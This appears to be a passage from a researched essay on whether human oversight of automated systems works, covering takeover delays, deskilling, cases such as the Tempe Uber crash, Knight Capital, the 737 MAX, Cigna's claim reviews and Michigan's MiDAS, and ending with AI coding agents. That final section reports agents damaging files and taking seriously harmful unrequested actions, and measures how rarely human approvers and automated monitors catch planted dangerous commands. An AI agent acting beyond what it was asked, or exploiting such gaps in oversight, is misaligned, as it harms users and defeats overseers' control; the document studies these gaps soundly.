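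The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping covers drivers who do not respond when the car asks them to take over. The car normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds after the request before it starts to bring itself to a stop. If the danger is too close for that, it has to begin an emergency manoeuvre itself. Ten seconds may not be enough for a driver to take over, but the car has to act even if the driver is asleep.

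### Out of the loop

Part of the delay comes from what people were doing before the failure. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this by having people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. When the program failed, participants who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. The delay also depended on how much control they had kept before the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought participants lost awareness mainly because they had shifted from working on the information to passively receiving it.

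In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated and compared this order with people's performance using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if performance improved with every step up in automation and −1 if it worsened with every step. With more automation, routine performance improved (average tau +0.51), but people did worse when the system failed completely and they had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Researchers compare a more automated system to a taller tree, which has farther to fall, and call this the lumberjack effect.

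The effect was strongest in experiments that compared a system that only analysed information with one that also chose what to do. There, tau was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. This suggests that people who keep making decisions are better prepared to take over than people who only approve or watch the system's decisions.

But the −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments, both with members of Onnasch's own group in Berlin. Tau measures how consistently performance fell, not how far, so a tau of −1 could describe a delay of half a second or half a minute. In 15 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students or, in one case, Air Force staff who were new to the task, so the results may not apply to professionals.

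Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect on experts in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Their paper's title, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, indicates that they did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested the effect properly. The effect remains reasonably well supported for people doing fairly simple tasks, but it is uncertain for trained crews in complicated plants.

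### Skills that fade

Skill fades over months or years, more slowly than awareness, which can fade within minutes. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well. With the autopilot and other aids off, they strayed significantly from 5 of 48 assigned altitudes during the arrival, compared with 1 of 48 when the automation flew. They also controlled their speed somewhat less well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position and the next step without the navigation computer. Only one pilot avoided a significant error in this test. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon the landing if the runway is not in sight, and three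 descended below the minimum safe altitude.

The researchers then introduced instrument faults and secretly switched off the system that would have announced them. When an altimeter failed, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 let the aircraft get close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and half of them triggered the stall warning at least four times. Faster alarms would not have helped these pilots much, because almost all of them noticed the fault immediately and lost time in understanding it and choosing a response.

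Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flights had more trouble with navigation and with the false airspeed. Casner and colleagues suggest that following what the automation does may preserve these skills. Nobody had tested the same pilots before their years with automation, so the study cannot show how much skill they had lost. The pilots also had to manage without the advice a real copilot would give.

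*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) did measure the same work before and after automation, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps, which are growths in the bowel. It covered only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to Sánchez, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

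The 19 doctors were experienced, so a decline within three months would be worrying. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, so a change in the patients, the season or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. AI exposure was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones.

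*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear loss of skill in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, although most of that difference disappeared after adjusting for differences between patients.

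These results conflict less than they seem. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, but the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss might therefore be temporary. Their estimate for the experienced doctors is also imprecise, with a confidence interval that allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Polish arrangement is more relevant to oversight, since an overseer usually has to take over from a system that was working a moment ago.

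### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a detailed timeline of the crash in 2019.

The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before the car responded because it was worried about false alarms, so the warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

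No driver could have reacted to that warning in time. The fastest average takeover in Zhang's collection took 0.69 seconds. The safety driver's oversight was therefore symbolic to the extent that it relied on the car's alarm.

The driver's job was to watch the road, which would have given her more time to react. At 44 miles per hour, a car that brakes hard on a dry road needs about 28 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds without braking. If the driver takes another 1.5 seconds to react, she has to recognise the danger about three seconds before the impact to stop in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The driver had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the impact.

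The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each test car to one. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits this case only partly, because the driver had enough control to affect the outcome, although Uber had removed the protections that would have compensated for her lapse.

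### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The trading firm Knight Capital had more time to intervene, but this did not save it. An order against the firm by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes what happened on 1 August 2012.

Knight had installed new software on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new software reused the signal that switched it on. When the market opened at 9:30, the server began sending orders without keeping track of those it had already filled. In 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

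From about 8:01, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error with the old function, but staff generally did not read them. Someone who had understood the first email would have had about 89 minutes to stop the server before the opening, when it began making bad trades.

Once trading began, the staff could change the system but did not know where the fault was. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too and increased the losses. Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency and tried to diagnose the problem while the system kept trading. Its main tool for monitoring positions raised no automatic alerts, so staff had to watch it.

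Knight would have lost some business by disconnecting the router before looking for the fault, but that cost would have been small compared with losing $10 million a minute. A rule to disconnect first removes most of the time needed to understand the problem and choose a response. Staff would have needed to recognise only that the positions were far outside normal limits.

### The 737 MAX cutout switches

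Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor for the angle of attack. In both accidents, that sensor gave false readings soon after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on their control columns, but it could start again five seconds after they let go.

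The Boeing 737 MAX had two cockpit switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor, which stopped the automated system MCAS from pushing the nose down. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. A US House committee later reported that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had called the outcome catastrophic. Crews in real flights also had to deal with false warnings about speed, altitude and an approaching stall. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

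The switches did work once, on the evening before the first crash, when another Lion Air crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, the crew used the switches and completed the flight. Like the Allegheny screeners, they dealt with the immediate case but left the fault in place. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's fault report left out important details, including that they had used the switches. Mechanics did not find the faulty sensor, and the next crew took off with it.

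The crew of the Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 used the switches about 35 to 40 seconds after MCAS first acted. By then the stabiliser was already pointing the nose down. The switches stopped MCAS from moving it further but also disabled the electric trim that could move it back. The pilots could only turn a wheel by hand, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the forces on the tail made this extremely difficult. The flight data suggest that they later turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

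Investigators disagree about how much better the crew could have done. Boeing's instructions allowed pilots to correct the stabiliser electrically before cutting the power, and American and French investigators criticised Ethiopia's final report for saying too little about the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce thrust. Even if the crew made mistakes, they found and used the stop switch and still did not regain control of the aircraft. A switch that freezes a system in a dangerous position does not bring it to what the AI Act calls a halt in a safe state.

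Boeing eventually changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once for each event and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. These changes give a slow crew much more time to work out what is happening.

### Emergency stops and train vigilance devices

The international standard for emergency stops on machines, ISO 13850, avoids some of these problems. It requires the stop function to be available at all times and to override the machine's other functions. After someone presses the button, the machine must stay stopped until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset alone must not restart it. The stop may cut the power immediately or bring the machine to rest under control first, whichever is safer. A saw blade that keeps spinning after a power cut, for instance, may need a powered brake.

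The standard also says that an emergency stop does not replace guards and other protection. EU machinery law has the same rule, and it does not require a stop button where one would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. For the robot arm that crosses its cell in half a second, a fence that keeps people out gives more protection than a stop button.

Trains have a control for the opposite case, in which the machine has to stop because the driver has failed. The oldest kind, the dead man's pedal, applies the brakes when the driver's foot comes off it. At Waterfall, near Sydney, a driver probably had a heart attack in 2003, and the weight of his legs seems to have kept the pedal down. The train left the track on a curve and seven people died. A guard at the back had an emergency brake but did not use it in time. In Canada, an inquiry into a 1986 collision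 at Hinton, which killed 23 people, found that drivers commonly held the pedal down with something heavy.

A vigilance device is meant to solve this by requiring a fresh action from the driver. If the driver has done nothing for a set time, often about a minute, a light or buzzer comes on, and the train brakes automatically unless the driver presses a button or pedal. This will stop a train whose driver has collapsed. But the prompt is regular and the correct response is always the same, so drivers can learn to respond by habit, and rail researchers have long been concerned that they can do so even when drowsy.

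Suppose alert train drivers respond to 99.9% of a vigilance device's prompts and drowsy drivers respond to 80%. A response is then only 1.25 times as likely from an alert driver, so it is very weak evidence that the driver is paying attention. The device can also react too late. If a driver collapses just after responding, on a train travelling at 100 km/h with a 60-second interval between prompts and a seven-second warning, the train covers almost 1.9 km before the brakes begin to work. The device protects against a long absence on a clear line, but not against a missed signal a few hundred metres ahead. Making reviewers click "confirm" every few minutes to prove that they are awake would probably have similar weaknesses.

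### Stops that need no person

Automatic protection has a good record where people are too slow. In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared crash rates for cars with and without collision-avoidance systems. Cars that only warned the driver had 27% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, and cars that also braked by themselves had 50% fewer. The owners may have differed in other ways, but the larger reduction is consistent with the fact that automatic braking does not have to wait for the driver.

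At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut itself down within seconds, before the operators began to misread the valve. Stock exchanges in the United States automatically halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, as they did four times in March 2020. Light curtains in factories stop a machine when a person breaks the beam, and engineers calculate how far away to put them:

minimum distance = approach speed × total stopping time + an allowance for reaching past the beam

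If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the machine takes half a second to stop, the beam must be at least 0.8 metres, plus the allowance, from the danger. This time budget includes no human delays, and an inspector can check it with a stopwatch and a tape measure.

Automatic stops can also fail. MCAS was an automatic response to a dangerous angle of attack, and so were the commands that threw passengers against the ceiling on Qantas Flight 72. Uber added its delay because a test car that brakes unnecessarily may cause a crash behind it. Automatic protection is therefore safest where stopping does little harm and the trigger is something simple that independent sensors can measure. People remain more useful for faults that develop slowly or that nobody foresaw, like the repeated pitch-downs that led the Qantas crew to land.

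The evidence supports the view that effective oversight depends on conditions, and time is one of the easiest to check. The first Lion Air crew showed that trained people with a working control and some help can take over in time, as defenders of human oversight argue. But critics are right that a stop control alone means little. At Knight, nobody knew what to stop, and on the Ethiopian flight, using the stop control left the aircraft in danger. A human overseer who waits for an alarm is close to useless against failures that do their harm within a second or two.

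To test whether people can stop a particular system in time, an organisation could introduce faults without warning, in a simulator or a safe test area, while the usual overseers do their usual work. It would set the time until harm for each fault beforehand, then measure the time from the first visible sign until the system was safe. People who never responded would count as failures. If the overseers succeeded 59 times in a row, the organisation could be 95% confident only that they succeed at least 95% of the time. Showing a success rate of at least 99% with the same confidence would take 299 successes in a row.

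Researchers should also run the same faults with the stop control secretly disconnected, to see how much harm other protections already prevent. If overseers in most workplaces stopped nearly all faults in time, and harm rose sharply without the control, the defenders would be right that intervention works. If disconnecting the control barely changed the amount of harm, even for faults that take minutes to cause it, the critics would be right that stop controls mostly reassure people.

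## Do overseers have the time and authority to disagree?

An organisation can hire a capable reviewer, supply good evidence and a working "reject" button, and still leave that person powerless by assigning too many cases or making it difficult or risky to disagree. A safety driver has only seconds to respond because the car is moving, but a doctor who reviews insurance claims has only seconds if an employer has organised the work that way.

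### One second per claim

Many American states require an insurance company's doctor to review a health claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled some of these reviews. A system called PxDx compared claims with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for each diagnosis, and flagged the mismatches. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Company documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

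At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Someone who did nothing else for 42 eight-hour days would have had ten seconds for each. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 denied claims would have taken 25,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for about 74 doctors.

Cigna's savings depended on this speed. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it had been cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the team behind the system, said reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, so a doctor who stopped to open files would have fallen behind.

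One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, was a doctor. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

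Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings. It also said that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over the system, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before they approved a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

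The company has a reasonable point about simple rules. If a claim plainly lacks an accepted diagnosis code, a fast denial may be correct, and a doctor may have little to add. But then the doctor's signature adds no protection, although it suggests to the patient that a doctor has considered the case. ProPublica did not report how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and we cannot work out the number from appeals. In a later article, ProPublica quoted a congressional committee's figures for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, where patients appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval and won about 80% of the appeals. But those refusals were a different kind of decision, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

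No court has yet decided whether signing a batch counts as a doctor's review. In March 2025, a federal court in California dismissed the patients' main claim, for benefits under their plans, and removed three of the six named plaintiffs. It let the other three argue that Cigna had breached its duty to act in members' interests, and two of them also argue that Cigna had broken state law, which they say reserves decisions about medical necessity for licensed doctors. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed another plaintiff, leaving two. Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs apply for class-action status on 29 October 2026. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

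### Twenty seconds per target

Press reports describe a similar problem in Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), an anonymous source said that staff often acted only as a "rubber stamp". The source reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. The magazine also reported that the military knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

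If the account is accurate, what the reviewer checks matters as much as how long the check takes. A reviewer who confirms only that the target is male can catch women the system has wrongly marked, but will approve every wrongly marked man, even if the check takes a minute.

The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) rejects the account. In its full reply to the *Guardian*, it describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denies using AI to identify militants. It says the database is not a list of people eligible for attack, and that IDF directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the IDF repeated in October 2026 that it does not let AI select targets. *NAZA* is a documentary co-directed by Yuval Abraham, who wrote the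 2024 article. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* criticises the film for not verifying testimony independently, and notes that the film's 24 anonymous interviewees do not all corroborate one another because they discuss different subjects.

Human Rights Watch (2024) looked for evidence that did not come from anonymous sources and found a February 2023 presentation by an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that rated people by their suspected association with an armed group. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology, which would be hard to reconcile with the description of Lavender as a simple database. But it could not document when or where the military used such tools, or what other intelligence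 it combined them with, so its findings do not confirm the 20-second figure.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the two accounts agree that a person comes after the machine, but disagree about what that person does. Both could be true if directives required an independent examination and analysts under pressure skipped it. According to The Conversation, another Israeli intelligence source had said earlier that it was "not feasible at all" for a person to review every AI-generated target. Logs showing which files analysts opened before each approval, and for how long, would settle most of the dispute.

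Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that when an army can produce thousands of targets and approve them in seconds, a human signature on each strike shows very little about who is being killed or why. His article is a polemic against the whole campaign, and his argument depends on the disputed claim that approvals took seconds. But he is right that a reviewer who sees one case at a time cannot judge the strikes as a whole.

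### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency is one of the few public agencies that have gone back and counted their own errors. In October 2013, it introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud by comparing what claimants and employers had reported. MiDAS could spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks, so someone who had worked for six weeks and then claimed benefits seemed to have hidden income. It sent suspects a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and people who did not answer within ten days could receive a fraud finding by default. The penalty was up to four times the amount in question, plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

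The state later reviewed the findings made up to August 2015:

| Fraud findings | Number | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No human involvement | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of 22,427 automatic findings produced the more widely quoted error rate of 93%.

Cases with staff involvement had a much lower error rate, so the oversight may have had a real effect. The count may even understate that effect, because it leaves out any accusations that staff stopped. But the cases were not assigned at random, and staff may have received the clearer ones. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from an investigation to a click, and about 9,900 people or households still received a false fraud finding after an employee had taken part.

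The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015, after claimants sued. In July 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, by which time some claimants had waited almost nine years.

### Advisers without a veto

In 2020, the government cancelled exams in England because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, graded students by algorithm. Teachers knew the students' work but could not override the algorithm. They submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject, and the algorithm assigned grades using the rankings and the school's earlier results. In subjects with more than about 15 students at a school, it gave the teachers' grades no weight.

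An external group advised Ofqual on grading but could not reject the algorithm. Ofqual chose the model, and ministers had told it to keep results broadly in line with previous years. The Royal Statistical Society offered two statisticians to help, but later said they did not join because Ofqual wanted a confidentiality agreement that would have barred them for years from commenting publicly on the model. The agreement would have stopped them from warning the public, which advisers can otherwise do even without a veto.

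When A-level results came out in England on 13 August 2020, about 39% of grades were lower than teachers had proposed. Students protested, and four days later the government and Ofqual let them keep the teachers' grade if it was higher. Public pressure had overridden the algorithm after the formal advisers could not. But the teachers' grades were generous, and the share of A-levels graded A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly two-fifths. Many of the reductions were therefore probably not errors, even though the algorithm could not identify which students deserved them.

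### Why it is safer to follow the system

Even overseers with formal authority to disagree have to consider how using it could affect them. A clerk who approves a wrong output can blame the system the employer bought and told everyone to use, but wrongly rejecting a sound output is the clerk's own mistake, often recorded with their name and written reason.

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a probability q that an output is wrong. Let F be the blame for following a wrong output and R the blame for rejecting a sound one. An overseer who wants to minimise blame will override only if

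q × F > (1 − q) × R, which means q > R ÷ (R + F)

If approving a wrong output and overriding a correct one do equal harm to the public, the overseer should override any output that is more than 50% likely to be wrong. But if a mistaken override brings nine times as much blame as a mistaken approval, an overseer who wants to avoid blame will override only when that chance is above 90%. Outputs with a 60% or 80% chance of being wrong will go through, even though the overseer has read them carefully and suspects they are wrong. Training in automation bias would not help, because this overseer does not trust the system too much.

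An experiment published in 2025 by Michael Bernstein and colleagues shows how this could arise in medicine. Mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Half held the radiologist liable when an AI system had missed it too, compared with 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed, even though the patient suffered the same harm. Real juries hear evidence from both sides and discuss it, so the gap in court may differ.

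Overseers can also have more to fear from following a system than from overriding it. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a murder, the case may be widely reported, but hardly anyone hears about a defendant who stayed in jail and would have been harmless. A recommendation to release gives the judge some protection from blame, though perhaps not enough, which may be one reason American judges so often overrode such recommendations. Elish's cases show that overseers are also sometimes blamed for following a system. An employer therefore has to find out whether its own staff are more afraid of wrongly following the system or of wrongly overriding it.

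### When discretion does harm

More time and authority would not always improve decisions, because overseers can use them badly or for purposes the system's designers did not share.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges who were free to ignore risk scores. Virginia began giving judges these scores in 2002 for people convicted of certain nonviolent crimes, to keep the 25% at lowest risk out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after the change, and compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of a cutoff. People with low scores received shorter sentences and people with high scores longer ones, but the researchers detected no overall fall in imprisonment or reoffending.

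Judges' discretion explains part of this. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so their age raised their scores, but judges were often lenient with them anyway. This leniency weakened the scores' effect on public safety, but it was not necessarily a mistake, because many people think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime. Racial disparities also grew in the courts that seemed to use the scores most, which is harder to defend.

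In a 2023 paper on bail decisions, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that overrides by 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm's predictions. The other 10% improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness, and seemed to make better use of information it lacked, much as the Allegheny screeners did. Giving all judges more discretion would therefore mostly make predictions worse, but removing it entirely would lose the contribution of the best judges.

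Overseers can also follow advice selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, in which people used predictions about teachers to decide whose contract a school should not renew. Some participants believed the predictions came from an algorithm, and others believed they came from a human expert.

| Experiment | Participants | Did people defer more to the algorithm than to an expert? | Did they follow advice more when it matched an ethnic stereotype? |
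|---|---|---|---|
| First | 605 | No | Not tested |
| Second | 904 | No | Yes |
| Third | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call the pattern in the second experiment selective adherence. It is worrying because the overseer corrects errors for some groups but not others, so a system equally inaccurate for everyone can still produce unequal decisions. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a national scandal in which the tax authority had used an algorithm with discriminatory effects and wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. That explanation is plausible but untested, and the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

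The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test of whether overseers stop discrimination. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking, in Italy and Germany, to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some used a system that discriminated by gender, and others used one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent the discriminatory one from discriminating. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, though the professionals' own prejudices still affected those decisions.

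These participants were free to disagree, but in later interviews they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override. Discrimination also shows up only across many decisions, so one woman's rejection looks much the same whether the system is fair or not. In this experiment, choosing a fairer system did more good than asking people to correct an unfair one.

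### What an override rate can show

How often staff reject a system's outputs does not by itself show whether they have real control, although organisations sometimes cite the rate as evidence of control and critics cite low rates as evidence against it. In Poland, for example, job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the category but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to official figures collected by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. Critics blamed lack of time and fear of supervisors' reactions, among other things. Those explanations are worth investigating, but the rate would also be low if the program had nearly always been right.

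The override rate mixes the quality of the system with the quality of the reviewer:

override rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Here p is again the share of outputs that are wrong, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. Very different workplaces can have the same override rate, as these invented figures for 10,000 outputs show:

| System and reviewer | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs caught | Sound outputs rejected | Override rate |
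|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewer | 200 | 180 | 20 | 2% |
| Poor system, absent reviewer | 2,000 | 120 | 80 | 2% |
| Poor system, careful reviewer | 3,000 | 2,700 | 300 | 30% |
| Good system, suspicious reviewer | 500 | 150 | 2,850 | 30% |

In each of the first two workplaces, the reviewer approves 9,800 outputs, of which 20 are wrong in the first and 1,880 in the second. A second person who rechecked 100 randomly chosen approvals from each would probably find about 19 mistakes in the second workplace and none in the first. The recheck would take perhaps a day or two and reveal more than years of override statistics. It would also help in cases like SCHUFA's, where a lender's staff nearly always follow a score.

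The person who rechecks a case should not know what the system or the first reviewer decided, because this may influence them too. They should also recheck a sample of overrides, since reviewers can reject correct outputs as well as approve wrong ones. To find out why a reviewer missed an error, the organisation needs a record of which evidence the reviewer opened, how long they had, how many cases were waiting and what happened to colleagues who had disagreed with the system.

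Some of the critics' strongest real cases concern time and authority. Michigan's figures come from the state itself, and Cigna's own documents show how little time its doctors spent, though the company disputes this. But these cases became public because something had gone badly wrong, so they cannot show how common such arrangements are. The research on judges and discrimination also weakens the case of defenders who rely on the power to override, because people with that power often failed to use it well. The conditional view fits the evidence best, provided that time and authority are treated as necessary but not sufficient for oversight to work.

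A fair test would randomly assign existing reviewers in several organisations to get twice as long per case, a written promise that nobody would penalise a reasoned override, both, or neither. Independent experts would then recheck a sample of everyone's decisions, perhaps including some with planted errors. If the extra time and protection greatly increased the share of errors caught without a matching rise in false alarms, employers would know that working conditions had been holding their reviewers back. If neither change made much difference because reviewers still missed most errors, the critics' doubts about human judgement would be justified. If reviewers working as usual already caught most errors, the defenders would be right.

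## Can people supervise AI agents?

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. An overseer therefore has more to check than a single score or scan. A developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug can read the finished code, but the code may not show whether the agent opened a password file or deleted data along the way.

Small risks also add up over a long task. Suppose each action has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. Over 50 actions, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 22%. An overseer who stops 60% of harmful actions cuts this to about 10%. Over 500 actions, the same overseer cuts the chance only from 92% to 63%.

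Agents act within seconds, so an overseer has little time to notice and stop a fault. One person may also run several agents at once, and then has to divide that time among them.

### Prompts, interruptions and logs

People supervise agents in the same three ways as other automated systems: by answering approval prompts before the agent acts, by watching and interrupting, or by reading a log of its actions afterwards. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but only 20% said they logged or audited its actions.

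*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several designs for approving an agent's actions. Some agents ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Others work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, and need no approval for anything that stays inside it. The AI company Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut the number of approval prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, by 84%. If the remaining 16% included all the dangerous prompts, these would make up about six times as large a share of the prompts a user sees, which should make them easier to catch.

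Most approval prompts show only the raw command on a single line, which may not reveal what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but, if approved, allows whatever code the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, often because the user had switched the prompts off. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. Because the reports cover only cases where damage occurred, they cannot show how often prompts prevented it.

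### What Claude Code's users approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a figure of 97% and says that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Like other override rates, this figure alone cannot show whether people are really checking. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they do disagree when they have something readable to judge. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates do not measure the same kind of vigilance.

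To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

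Anthropic also ran the same commands through "auto mode", an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as risky, which blocked 89% of them. The testers had caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, or about 5%, so people added little as a backup.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its product and does not report how often testers rejected safe commands. But a lack of personal stakes alone can't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were low from the start.

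Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. A model also graded the harm.

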